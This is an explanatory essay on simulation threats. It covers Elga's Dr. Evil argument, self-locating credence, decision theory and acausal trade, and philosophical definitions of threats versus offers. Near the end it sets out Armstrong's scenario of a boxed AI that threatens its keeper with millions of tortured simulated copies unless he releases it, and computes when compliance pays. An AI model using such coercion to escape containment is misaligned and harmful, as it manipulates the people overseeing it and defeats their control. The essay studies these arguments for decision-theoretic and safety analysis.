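# Simulation threats: when a proposal to simulate an agent is coercion and when it is a trade

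## The problem and the ideas it needs

In a simulation threat, someone tells an agent that simulated copies of it exist, or will exist, and that each copy's treatment will depend on what that copy does. No copy can tell that it isn't the original. Philosophers, decision theorists and writers on AI safety have discussed such proposals since the early 2000s, in a few papers and many forum posts. They still disagree about whether the agent should give in, treat the proposal as a fair trade, or ignore it.

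Suppose that Ines owns a wood and plans to fell it next week. A company she has never dealt with, but knows never lies, writes to her that it wants the wood left standing. It cannot physically reach the wood or Ines, but it has built nine exact copies of her in a computer, each with her memories and sitting at a copy of her desk, reading the same letter. The company will give each copy twenty pleasant years if she decides to spare the wood, or a year of misery if she decides to fell it. After reading the letter, Ines cannot tell from her experience whether she is the woman who owns the wood or one of the copies.

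It is unclear whether the company is offering Ines a trade or threatening her. The twenty years make the letter look like an offer of payment, though an odd one, since the original makes the sacrifice and the copies get the reward. The misery makes it look like hostage-taking. The distinction matters because many people in this debate think that a sensible agent accepts good trades and refuses to give in to threats.

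### Instances, worlds and weights

An instance is one running occurrence of an agent. Ines has ten instances, nine in the company's computer and one at a real desk. The real desk is in base reality, the world that is not itself a simulation. The company is the simulator, since it runs the nine and decides how they fare. Simulations can also be nested. If the company's own office were a program on someone else's machine, base reality would be at least one level further down, and Ines's wood would be simulated, just as her copies' woods are.

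Ines may be unsure whether the copies exist, which is an ordinary question about what the world is like. She may also be unsure which instance she is. A belief about which instance she is is called a self-locating belief, and she can lack it while knowing every other fact. Adam Elga (2002), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, borrows an example from Robert Stalnaker. O'Leary is spending the night in the trunk of a car. He knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at one, he knows exactly how the night goes but not what time it is.

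Elga argues that O'Leary should give the two hours equal credence. His general principle is that when several predicaments belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside, a person should think each equally likely to be her own. The principle gives each of Ines's ten instances a probability of one tenth, so she should be 90% confident that she is a copy. Without the restriction to a single world, anyone who could imagine being a deceived brain in a vat would have to take that possibility as seriously as ordinary life, a result Elga calls absurd. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects even to the restricted principle, because such principles usually treat uncertainty as if it were risk, supplying a precise number where the evidence may not support one.

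Counting instances gets harder when there are many worlds, and harder still when there are infinitely many. Writers on the subject then use measure, the weight given to a world or branch when adding up outcomes across all of them. Suppose that Ines no longer trusts the letter, and that reality has two branches. In the first, with measure 0.01, the company is real and runs 900 copies of her. In the second, with measure 0.99, a prankster sent the same letter and there are no copies. The copies weigh 900 × 0.01 = 9 in total and the two originals weigh 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, so on this count she is again 90% likely to be a copy. If each simulated instance had only a hundredth of the weight of one made of ordinary matter, the copies would weigh 0.09 in total, and the probability that she is a copy would fall to about 8%.

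There is no agreed way to set these weights. Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Hour I First Believed*, describes one proposal, the physicist Max Tegmark's multiverse, in which every logically coherent mathematical universe exists and simpler ones exist "more". Nate Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, grants that some copies of him across such a multiverse are in simulations, but thinks they probably count for little "compared to raw physics". David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, guesses that the simulated share is quite high, but neither author gives a calculation.

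Even if Ines knew the probability that she is a copy, what she should do would still depend on what she wants. Suppose first that she wants a pleasant life, and that felling the wood would give her five good years. Her preferences are instance-weighted, meaning they concern her own experiences, weighted by how many instances have them and how real those instances are. If she spares the wood, she can expect 0.9 × 20 = 18 good years. If she fells it, she can expect 0.1 × 5 good years less 0.9 × 1 of misery, a total of −0.4. The letter therefore gives her a very strong reason to spare the wood.

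Now suppose Ines wants the timber money only to build a clinic in the town. This preference is outward-directed, since it concerns the state of the world, whatever Ines herself experiences. A copy builds no real clinic by felling a simulated wood or by living twenty pleasant years. Only the original's choice affects the clinic, so she should fell the wood however many copies there are. The company could still persuade her to spare the wood by promising to build two clinics in the real town if her copies spare theirs. It would then be offering something she values, and she would care about the number of clinics rather than the number of copies. Most people presumably have preferences of both sorts.

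Rolf Nelson, who had proposed deterring a hostile AI in this way, saw the difficulty early. In December 2007, on the blog where he also posted *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he listed ways an AI might be "deterrence-proof". For example, its goals might refer explicitly to things "outside any simulation", or it might respond by making many simulated copies of itself.

### Decision theories and acausal trade

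Whether Ines should comply also depends on what we think a choice determines. The standard illustration is Parfit's hitchhiker, named for the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveler is stranded in the desert without cash. The driver who stops is very good at predicting people and cares only about money. He will take her to town if he predicts that she will withdraw $100 there and give it to him. He cannot force her to pay, and she has no way to commit herself in advance.

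An agent who follows causal decision theory chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences. At the cash machine, the traveler would already have been rescued, and paying would only cause her to lose $100. If she follows the theory, she would therefore keep the money. The driver foresees this and leaves her in the desert.

Under policy-based decision theories, the best known of which are updateless and functional decision theory, she chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs or someone predicts it, including in the driver's prediction. She compares the policy of paying, and being picked up, with the policy of not paying, and being left behind, and she pays. The driver need not be infallible. If she values the rescue at $1,000,000 and he predicts correctly with probability *p*, paying is the better policy when *p* × 999,900 exceeds (1 −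 *p*) × 1,000,000, or when *p* is above roughly 50.003%.

She does need a driver whose behavior depends on hers. If he gave a lift to everyone he met, a policy-based traveler would keep her $100, just as the causal one does. Soares uses this point to argue against readers who imagine that such agents are friendly by nature. These agents cooperate when, and only when, it gets them more of what they want.

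Which traveler is rational is still disputed. *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a critical blog post, explains that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, who developed the theory, think one should judge a pattern of behavior by how good it is for the agent. The post responds, about a related puzzle, that the rational choosers may be the ones who end up poorer. Two commenters under Matolcsi's post disagree about nearly the same case. One finds it puzzling that a theory would make a person's earlier self want to overrule her later self, who knows strictly more. The other finds this unsurprising because her incentives have changed by the time she is at the cash machine, which is exactly why she would have liked to commit herself beforehand.

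A causal traveler who could sign a binding contract in the desert would sign it, because signing would cause the driver to take her, but that does not make her a policy-based agent. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni distinguishes making commitments that causally affect other people's predictions from behaving as if committed where no such effect exists. The distinction matters for Ines because she had no chance to commit herself before the company built its copies. A causal Ines can therefore only ask which instance she probably is and what her act will cause from there. A policy-based Ines chooses for all ten instances at once, and can also ask whether the company would have built any copies if it could foresee that she would fell the wood regardless.

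If predictions can replace contact, two parties can make a deal without ever meeting, which is called acausal trade. Alexander explains it with two players in separate rooms who must each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Neither can send a message, but each has a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each can make an offer to the simulated opponent, see that the opponent would accept and keep to it, and know that the opponent is doing the same in the other room, so both cooperate. Alexander's larger example has two superintelligent AIs in different universes. One wants paperclips and spares a small civilization in its own universe. In exchange, the other, which wants to protect sentient beings, turns an uninhabited star into paperclips. Both examples assume perfect simulation, and it is far from obvious that real agents could predict each other well enough.

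### How the debate developed

In August 2002 Elga circulated his paper about a villain who learns that he has a duplicate, and *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* published it in 2004. In 2007 Nelson proposed on the SL4 mailing list that people publicly promise to have a future friendly AI simulate hostile ones, so that a real hostile AI would have to wonder whether it was being tested. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong reversed the roles. He imagined an AI shut in a box that tells its keeper it is simulating a million copies of the keeper and will torture them unless it is let out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it "anthropic capture". In 2022 Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that neither rewarding simulated copies of a hostile AI nor punishing them would persuade the real one to leave humanity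 a share of the universe. Matolcsi replied in 2024 with a plan that relies on rewards, which Soares and others disputed at length in the comments.

Matolcsi says he had heard pieces of the plan from various people and was frustrated to find no full statement of it. The debate is therefore more developed in comment threads than in journals, and several of its main arguments exist only as replies to other people's arguments.

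### What the simulations are for

The people in this history simulate an agent for different reasons, which are easy to confuse. Some only want to predict what the agent will do. The driver in the desert, for example, could run a copy of the traveler, watch whether it pays, and switch it off. He has no interest in the copy's welfare and makes no promises about it, and a good psychological theory would serve him equally well. Alexander's two players also use their simulations only to predict.

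A simulator can also run copies in order to reward them. Matolcsi would give some planets outside the simulation to a simulated AI that spares its humans, and even an AI with outward-directed goals could value that payment. The company's twenty pleasant years are also a reward, but they appeal to Ines only if she cares about her own experiences. It isn't obvious that a forecast alone could replace the copies here, because the copies receive the payment and their number affects how likely the agent thinks it is to be one of them.

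Armstrong's boxed AI holds simulated copies of its keeper hostage and threatens to torture them. It gains nothing from the torture itself, and the copies are useful to it only because the keeper pities them or fears being one of them.

In practice the purposes mix. Anyone who rewards or punishes copies for what they do must first run them and watch, and so learns something about the original. Nelson's promise combined reward and punishment. A simulated AI that repented could finish the calculation it had been built to perform, and one that moved against humanity would be unplugged before finishing. The letter to Ines has the same mixture. It is also hard to say whether a copy who gets a year of misery is worse off than if the company had never taken an interest in Ines's wood, because then none of her nine copies would exist.

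## What makes a proposal a threat

A threat is easier to define in cases where nobody is simulated, but even there the word has two senses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* points out. "I'm going to kill you" can be a threat even if the speaker wants nothing from the listener. "If you touch that, I'll slug you" is an attempt to change what the listener does. From here on, "threat" has only the second sense, because only an attempt to change someone's behavior comes with terms that she could accept or refuse.

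### Two conditions

A robber tells a man he will break his arm unless the man hands over the $200 in his wallet. A shopkeeper sends a customer a flyer offering her a bicycle for $300 that is worth $400 to her. A blackmailer writes to a politician that he will tell the newspapers about her affair unless she pays him $5,000.

Each of the three says what they will do if the target agrees and what will happen otherwise, so we can't tell from the wording which of them is making a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* observes that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a pharmaceutical company selling a life-saving drug.

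In a 2024 comment under Matolcsi's post, Soares described a "technical-threat" as a proposal that the proposer would have no reason to make if the target were the sort to refuse, and that leaves the target worse off than if the proposer had never proposed anything. He mentioned these conditions in passing, to explain why an AI with instance-weighted preferences would ignore Matolcsi's offer.

We can make them more exact by comparing three outcomes: nobody proposes anything, the target accepts, or the target refuses. In the last two, the proposer does what he said he would. The table gives invented dollar values of each outcome for both parties. Breaking an arm gains the robber nothing and raises his risk of prison. The shopkeeper paid $250 for the bicycle and $2 for the flyer. Leaking the story takes the blackmailer some effort.

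| | No proposal | Target accepts | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in the alley | 0 | −200 | −20,000 |
| Robber | 0 | 200 | −1,000 |
| Customer | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Shopkeeper | 0 | 48 | −2 |
| Politician | 0 | −5,000 | −50,000 |
| Blackmailer | 0 | 5,000 | −500 |

Let *N*, *A* and *R* be the values to the proposer of making no proposal, having it accepted and having it refused. Soares's first condition is *A* > *N* > *R*, meaning that the proposer gains if the target accepts and loses if she refuses. If she will accept with probability *q*, the proposal is worth making when *qA* + (1 − *q*)*R* > *N*, or equivalently when *q* > (*N* − *R*)/(*A* − *R*). The robber needs a victim who is at least 83% likely to give in. The threshold is about 9% for the blackmailer and 4% for the shopkeeper.

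None of them would approach someone who was certain to refuse. The shopkeeper would not spend even $2 on a flyer for someone who will never ride a bicycle. The first condition therefore holds for both ordinary trade and robbery, so it cannot distinguish them.

The second condition must do that. Let *n*, *a* and *r* be the values of the same outcomes to the target. A proposal meets the second condition when *n* > *a* and *n* > *r*. The man in the alley would rather the robber had stayed at home, whether he loses his wallet or his arm, and the politician would rather the letter had never been sent. The customer is $100 better off if she buys the bicycle and no better or worse off if she throws the flyer away, so *a* > *n* = *r*, which is the pattern of a trade.

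The political philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed very similar inequalities in 1975, with *a* > *r* = *n* for an offer and *n* > *a* > *r* for a threat. Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, objects that people can make offers nobody wants and threats nobody fears. Someone who offers a handful of beans for a cow is making an offer, even though the owner would rather keep the cow. Someone who demands money and says he will scold anyone who refuses is making a threat, even though most people would rather take the scolding than pay. Both examples count against Steiner because his account requires accepting to be better than refusing. Soares's second condition doesn't require this, and it classifies both cases correctly because the cow's owner loses nothing by refusing, while the person facing the scolding is worse off whether she pays or refuses.

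The first condition is still needed, because it excludes some demands that we would ordinarily call threats. *Coercion* (2026), a university course handout on the philosopher Robert Nozick, describes a robber who has bet a friend that his victim will refuse to pay. He will carry out his threat if she refuses, but he hopes she does, because he would then win the bet. The handout uses the example to show that a person can coerce someone without wanting her to comply. The robber's demand leaves the victim worse off, but it is not a threat in Soares's sense, because a reputation for refusing would attract him, whereas it would keep an ordinary robber away.

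Soares's first condition concerns the proposer's motives, and his second concerns the target. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls an account of coercion "coercee-focused" if it explains coercion by how the target's situation changes. Soares's second condition would fit with such accounts, which, according to the paper, make up most recent philosophical work on coercion. His first condition is closer to what game theorists have written about threats.

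### Threats as commitments

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling says a threat is distinctive because the threatener would prefer not to carry it out. This adds a fourth outcome, in which the target refuses and the proposer lets the matter drop. If the victim refuses, the robber in the table would rather walk away than break an arm.

Schelling argues that to make a threat of this kind believable, the threatener must commit himself in advance, by arranging things so that he will have to carry it out or will want to. He can stake his reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to an agent whose pay depends on being ruthless. A driver who wants the right of way can speed up until he is unable to stop. If the commitment is convincing, the other driver will probably yield and they won't collide.

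In one of Schelling's numerical games, a player gets 2 if nobody threatens him, 1 if he gives in to a threat, and 0 if he defies it. This is again the order *n* > *a* > *r*. The threatener gets 1 if he makes no threat and 0 if he has to carry one out.

Schelling's test and Soares's first condition usually agree, but they can give different answers. Suppose that approaching a stranger costs a robber $50 in risk, and that he gets $20 worth of enjoyment from breaking an arm. If the victim refuses, the robber will gladly break his arm, since he would rather be down $30 than $50. By Schelling's test, he is not making a threat. But he would not approach anyone he knew would refuse, so he meets Soares's condition. Soares's condition seems more useful for deciding whether it helps to be a refuser.

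Schelling's example from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure* shows how a target can expose herself to a threat just by turning up. Angelo is holding a prisoner he means to execute. Torturing the prisoner is useful to Angelo only as a way to threaten the man's sister, so he has no reason to do it until she comes to plead for him. Angelo first asks her to sleep with him in exchange for her brother's life, and when she refuses, he threatens to have her brother tortured as well.

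If Isabella had stayed away, Angelo would have had nobody to threaten. His first proposal, though vile, is technically an offer, because her brother was going to die anyway and refusing leaves her no worse off than if Angelo had kept quiet.

### Warnings

Schelling prefers to say "warning" when the speaker would act anyway. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning if he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he presumably does not want to shoot anyone. A warning can benefit both sides, since the trespasser learns something true and may leave before the police arrive.

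A warning fails the second condition of the three-outcome test. The landowner would have called the police even if he had said nothing, so the bad result also occurs when nobody makes a proposal.

Nozick's example of an employer facing a union vote is harder to classify. The *Coercion* handout on Nozick sets out several versions. In one, the employer would rather stay in business but commits himself to closing the factory if the union wins, to frighten the workers. This is a threat. In another, he would prefer to close and tells the workers only to inform them, which makes it a warning. In the disputed version, he would close anyway and truthfully says so, but in the hope of changing the vote. A teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail is in much the same position, and Nozick's intuition is that the teacher is not threatening anyone.

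The inequalities support Nozick here. If the employer had kept quiet, the workers might have voted for the union and unexpectedly lost their jobs. His announcement gives them a chance to avoid that, whatever his motive. He may well meet the first condition, since he might not bother to tell workers who were certain to vote for the union, but much honest advice meets it too.

A threatener can exploit this distinction. Suppose the employer wants to stay open, but last month he signed a contract that will ruin him if he ever deals with a union, so that he could tell the workers about it today. He is now truthfully reporting what he would do anyway. Schelling notes in a footnote that when the commitment comes before the announcement, the first act is the threat and the second is "in effect, a 'warning.'" So we should compare the workers' position with what it would have been without the contract.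 The employer would not have signed it if he had known that they would ignore it, and without it they could have had both the union and their jobs.

### The dispute over the baseline

So far "no proposal" has meant what would have happened if the proposer had said nothing. Philosophers call the situation used for comparison the baseline, and they disagree about what it should be. Much of the modern discussion goes back to Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969), which compares a proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". That phrase could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and Nozick gives a case in which the two differ.

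A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for no reason connected with anything the slave does. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. The slave dislikes the task, but much less than he dislikes a beating. *Coercion*, Kiener's entry for the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, calls this the canonical example.

If the baseline is what usually happens, then *n* is a beating. Accepting is better than that and refusing is the same, so the owner is making an offer. If the baseline is what the slave is morally owed, then *n* is a morning without a beating. Then *n* > *a* > *r*, so the owner is making a threat.

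Nozick's solution is to use whichever baseline the target prefers when the two differ. The slave prefers the morally required course of events, so the proposal is a threat. In another case, a dealer who normally sells drugs to an addict for $20 says that today he will supply them only if the addict beats someone up. The addict prefers the usual arrangement to the morally required one, in which (we may suppose) nobody sells him drugs, so this proposal is also a threat.

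The philosopher Michael Gorr asks why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the baselines differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if preferences always decided whether a proposal is a threat, an employer who says he will fire people who do no work would be threatening them, since they would prefer to be paid for nothing.

Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* (1987) is the standard defense of a moral baseline, holds that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than she ought to be, though he accepts that other baselines suit other purposes. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout on Wertheimer, gives the example of a man who will save a drowning swimmer only if the swimmer agrees to pay him $10,000. The proposal may be an offer relative to the usual course of events, since the swimmer would otherwise drown, but it is a threat relative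 to the moral baseline if the man has a duty to help. Wertheimer also considers a third test, based on how the proposal seems to the person who receives it.

Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, argues against building morality into the definition. People who disagree about whether low-paid workers are coerced think they are arguing about freedom. If they had to settle everyone's rights before calling anything "coercion", the word would add nothing to the argument. Zimmerman thinks that when coercion is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people unfree, so a definition that starts from a prior wrong reverses the explanation. He would ask what the target could have done without the proposal. A highwayman's victim could have kept both his money and his life, whatever the highwayman normally does.

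Harry Frankfurt proposed comparing a proposal with what would happen without the proposer's intervention. *Coercion* (2026), a handout on Frankfurt from the same course, calls this the "subtraction baseline". His main argument for it concerns prices. Without the baker there is no bread, so a baker who raises his price is still making an offer, though a less attractive one. If we instead compared the proposal with the usual course of events, the baker would be threatening his customers, which seems wrong.

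Subtraction can also misclassify threats as offers. Stevens imagines a parent who tells a child that she will get no pocket money if she misbehaves. Without the parent, the child would have no pocket money anyway, so on the simplest version of Frankfurt's test the parent is making an offer. To handle such cases, Frankfurt adds that a proposal to withhold a benefit is a threat only if the target needs the benefit and cannot get it elsewhere, and if the proposer demands something unfair in return. Stevens answers that an employer who tells an embezzler to stop stealing or lose her job is making a fair demand but still threatening her. The fairness condition also brings back the moral judgments that Zimmerman wanted to keep out.

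It is also unclear what to remove in the slave case, because the beating goes ahead without the owner's proposal but not without the owner. Zimmerman's own example suggests that we should sometimes remove more than the proposal. In it, an employer offers a destitute man on an island a job at a miserable wage while preventing anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman thinks the right comparison is with the man's position if the employer had left him free to go.

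Soares's wording suggests that the baseline is a prediction of what would have happened if nobody had made the proposal. On this reading the slave receives an offer, which many readers will find hard to accept. The reading makes sense if we want to know what a policy of refusing would achieve. If the beatings have nothing to do with the slave's behavior, a slave known to refuse every such bargain would still be beaten. But if the owner keeps up the daily beatings because they make his bargains attractive, they resemble the employer's contract, and we should compare the slave's position with what it would have been if the practice had never started.

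A predictive baseline is what would have happened without the proposal, so whether the proposal is a threat depends on facts the target may not know. For example, a man on a riverbank might ask a drowning swimmer for $10,000 to save her. If he would have saved her for free had he not noticed her expensive watch, his demand is a threat, because without it she would have been safe and kept her $10,000. If he would otherwise have walked past, the same demand is an offer to trade.

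Raising the price of bread can also be a threat, if the baker is the only one in town and would have kept the old price for customers he knew would refuse to pay more. Stevens admits that his own criteria have a similar consequence for monopolists. This awkward result is a reason not to expect the technical sense of "threat" to match ordinary speech. The comparison is even harder when the target would not exist without the proposal, as with Ines's copies.

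### Proposals that mix reward and penalty

Some proposals, which philosophers call throffers, promise a reward for accepting and a penalty for refusing. In the standard pattern, *a* > *n* > *r*, the target does better than before if she accepts and worse than before if she refuses. Steiner treats throffers as a separate class. The Stanford entry counts them as threats because it classifies a proposal by whether the outcome the target likes less is below the baseline.

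On the definitions used here, a proposal with *a* > *n* > *r* is neither a threat nor a trade. Accepting it leaves a person better off than if nobody had made it, but refusing it leaves them worse off. The same words can be a threat to someone else. Suppose a man tells people that he will pay them $10 to carry a parcel and will hit them if they don't. A woman who values the effort at $6 comes out $4 ahead if she carries it, and she would have carried it for $10 without the threat. A woman who values her time at $15 loses $5 by agreeing and more by refusing, so for her *n* > *a* > *r* and the proposal is a threat.

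A proposal may even include a reward to make its threat effective. In another of Schelling's games, player A would get 5 if nobody interfered. Player B threatens to reduce this to 1 unless A changes his move. The threat alone fails because, if A changed his move, B would be tempted to take advantage and leave him with 0. When B also promises not to take advantage, A changes his move and gets 4. The promise is a kindness on its own, but combined with the threat it leaves A with 1 less than if B had not interfered.

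Stevens gives a cruder example, in which someone offers beans for a cow and adds that he will kill the owner if she refuses. Stevens calls this a throffer because he looks at how a proposal changes the appeal of each option, and the beans make handing over the cow a little more attractive. For Soares's purposes the question is whether the owner would rather have heard no proposal. She would, and the beans don't affect that answer.

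### What the technical sense leaves out

Whether a proposal is a threat in the technical sense does not determine whether it is wrong. A city that fines people for parking in front of hydrants is threatening each driver who would like to park there, but few people think this is unjust. It may even be permissible to threaten something that would be wrong to do. Finkelstein (2022), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, gives the example of a military commander who threatens an enemy with disproportionate retaliation, although carrying out the threat would not ordinarily be permissible.

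The law professor Mitchell Berman takes the opposite view, that a coercive threat is wrong when carrying it out would be wrong. Blackmail is a problem for this view, because a blackmailer may be entitled to talk to the newspapers. Stevens observes that we call a blackmailer's proposal a threat both when the blackmailer ought to keep the secret, as perhaps with an affair, and when the blackmailer ought to reveal it, as with an attempt to pervert the course of justice.

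A trade in the technical sense can also be repugnant. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, describes a millionaire who will pay for the treatment that a poor woman's child needs to survive, but only if she has sex with him. If she refuses, she is no worse off than if he had never appeared, so the proposal is a trade according to the inequalities. Feinberg argues that it is still coercive because she has no acceptable alternative.

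The definition also doesn't settle whether a threat excuses the person who gives in to it or invalidates her consent. Kiener imagines someone threatened with a broken window unless she kills another person. Nobody would excuse the killing. Wertheimer addresses this by adding a second requirement for coercion, that the target has no reasonable choice except to give in. Zimmerman requires the penalty to be considerably worse than compliance, and admits having no clear intuition about a person who hands over $199 to save a $200 blazer from ink.

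Frankfurt goes further, holding that a threat coerces only when it arouses a desire that the target cannot resist and does not want to act on. He therefore considers two hikers equally free if one avoids a path because a man on the hillside will start an avalanche and the other avoids it because the snow is about to fall by itself. The technical sense distinguishes these cases, because a reputation for stubbornness might discourage the man but would have no effect on the snow.

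Calling a proposal a threat also doesn't settle whether to give in to it. Most people would still advise the man in the alley to hand over his $200.

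## The view that the agent should comply

Elga thinks the target of a simulation threat should comply for the same practical reason that a robbery victim hands over his wallet. His conclusion is appealing partly because the target in his example is a villain and the people running the copy want to save the world. But the reasoning doesn't depend on who is in the right, and it works equally well when Armstrong's boxed AI makes the threat.

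### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth, when he receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force writes that it has just made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences always match Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the same letter. If Dup does what would amount to shutting down the battlestation and surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

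The letter contains no threat to harm the man on the moon, whom the Defense Force cannot reach. The letter can affect his decision only if he takes seriously the idea that he is not on the moon.

Elga gives Dr. Evil two lines of reasoning. In the first, he reasons that he and Dup are in the same subjective state, so he should be unsure which of them he is. If he is Dup and doesn't surrender, he will be tortured, and his plans aren't worth that risk, so he should surrender. In the second, a speech he might have made before any letter came, he says he is certain that he is Dr. Evil and that nobody can get into his battlestation. He says that if the Defense Force makes a duplicate, both he and the duplicate should stay certain, even though the duplicate will be wrong.

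Elga argues that only the first line of reasoning is correct. One objection is that Dr. Evil remembers growing up as a young mastermind, and people should normally trust their memories. But Dup has the same memories, and Dr. Evil knows it. Elga answers that he should trust them only as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil, because they don't show that he is the person it happened to. Similarly, someone who had received another person's childhood memories by transplant, including one of holding a teddy bear, could be sure that somebody once held the bear but doubt that it was her.

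### The argument for indifference

Dr. Evil might accept all this and still think it very unlikely that he is Dup. To rule that out, Elga needs a principle he calls INDIFFERENCE, according to which predicaments that feel the same and belong to the same world deserve equal credence. He defends it with three versions of a story about a man named Al, who in each version knows the researchers' plan in advance.

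In the first version, Duplication, researchers copy Al and his surroundings while he sleeps. When Al and the duplicate wake, neither can tell from his experience which one he is. Elga wants to show that Al should then be 50% confident that he is Al.

The second version, Toss and Duplication, adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. The researchers make the duplicate however it lands, so the toss shouldn't affect Al's opinion about who he is. The coin is there because Al knows its chances, while nobody has told him the chance that he is the duplicate. When he wakes, there are four possibilities: heads and he is Al (HA), heads and he is the duplicate (HD), tails and he is Al (TA), and tails and he is the duplicate (TD). Writing P for the credences Al should have and H for heads, Elga makes three claims:

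1. P(H) = 0.1
2. P(H given HA or TA) = 0.1
3. P(H given HA or TD) = 0.1

The first claim holds because Al knew the coin's chance beforehand and has learned nothing about the toss since. The second is that Al would learn nothing about the coin by finding out that he is Al. The third is the controversial one. It concerns what Al should think if he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

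The rest is algebra. Claims 2 and 3 give the same value, so by the definition of conditional probability

P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TA)] = P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TD)]

and therefore P(TA) = P(TD). By claim 1 the two tails possibilities add up to 0.9, so each is 0.45. Claim 2 then says that P(HA) / [P(HA) + 0.45] = 0.1, which makes P(HA) = 0.05. The two heads possibilities add up to 0.1, so P(HD) is also 0.05. Al's credence that he is Al is P(HA) + P(TA) = 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5. Since the toss has nothing to do with who he is, he should also be 50% confident in plain Duplication.

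Elga defends claim 3 with the last version, Coma. The researchers toss the coin and copy Al as before. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes and the duplicate goes into a coma; if it lands tails, the reverse happens. Whoever wakes can immediately tell that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, which is exactly the information in claim 3. Elga connects the earlier case to Coma with an intermediate one, in which both men wake and one falls into a coma five minutes later, and which becomes Coma when the delay is shortened to zero.

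Al went to bed 10% confident that the coin would land heads. Elga holds that the person who wakes in Coma should still be 10% confident, because he has neither gained nor lost any information about the toss.

Al could have predicted the night before that whoever woke up would have his memories and feel relieved to have survived, however the coin landed. This answers the objection that the man who wakes with those memories should conclude that the coin landed heads and he has survived. Elga also rejects a compromise he credits to the philosopher James Pryor, on which the memories are some evidence for heads and should raise Al's credence in it slightly above 10%.

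An appendix extends the argument to people who are unsure about many things besides who they are. The principle then covers any number of duplicates, and also people like O'Leary, who don't know what time it is. Elga applies it to a story the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell, about a maintenance man who is dusting brains in vats and notices that they are all running a program called "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If there are many such brains, and he is confident that they feel just as he does, he should think he is probably one of them.

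### When a self-interested agent complies

Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender. He assumes that the torture would be bad enough, but gives no general rule for how bad it has to be. We can derive one. Suppose that the Defense Force makes *n* duplicates, that an instance loses utility *T* if tortured, and that the real Dr. Evil loses utility *c* by surrendering. A duplicate loses nothing by surrendering, because he has no real battlestation to give up. By INDIFFERENCE, the reader of the letter should assign probability 1/(*n* + 1) to being the original and *n*/(*n* + 1) to being a duplicate.

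Expected cost of refusing: *nT*/(*n* + 1)

Expected cost of surrendering: *c*/(*n* + 1)

He should surrender when the first is larger, that is, when *nT* > *c*. If Dup is the only duplicate, this condition holds when being tortured would be worse for him than giving up his plans.

Suppose Dr. Evil would lose 30 good years to prison if he surrendered, and he considers the torture as bad as losing 2 good years. With one duplicate, his expected loss is 1 year if he refuses and 15 if he surrenders, so he should launch the bomb. With 20 duplicates, his expected loss is 20/21 × 2, or about 1.9 years, if he refuses and 30/21, or about 1.4, if he surrenders, so he should surrender. The expected losses are equal at 15 duplicates, so the Defense Force needs at least 16 to make surrender the better choice.

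If the letter also promises a duplicate something good for surrendering, *T* should include it. For Ines's nine copies, *T* is therefore 20 + 1 = 21 years and *nT* is 189 years, far more than the 5 good years she would gain by felling the wood.

The rule changes if surrendering also hurts the duplicates. Perhaps Dr. Evil finds surrender so humiliating that he would suffer equally in the laboratory or on the moon. Surrendering then harms him by *c*, whoever he is, and he should comply only when *nT*/(*n* + 1) > *c*. This requires *T* to be greater than *c*, so the Defense Force could not make up for milder torture by adding duplicates.

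### Armstrong's boxed AI

Armstrong posted his version on the forum LessWrong in February 2010. In it, Dave is guarding a superintelligent AI that can communicate only through a text terminal. As he is about to leave, the AI tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years.

So far, Dave has a reason to give in only if he pities the copies. But the AI adds that it will start each copy in the situation he was in five minutes ago, repeat his experiences since then, and torture only the copies that decide not to release it. It then asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

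Dave is in the same position as Dr. Evil, with releasing the AI in place of surrendering and millions of copies in place of Dup. The AI's use of the future tense is no evidence that the copies don't exist yet and that Dave is therefore the original, because a copy would read exactly the same words.

The threshold also works the same way, although *c* may be far larger. If Dave cares only about himself, the worst the AI can do to him after its release is probably to kill him, which would take away perhaps fifty good years. A thousand years of torture is much worse, so a single copy would be enough to make him comply.

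Suppose instead that he gives everyone's life equal weight, and expects the AI to kill eight billion people who would each have had forty more good years. If he released it, they would lose 320 billion good years. If he refused and there were three million copies, the copies would suffer 3 billion years of torture. He should refuse unless a year of torture is more than about a hundred times as bad as losing a good year.

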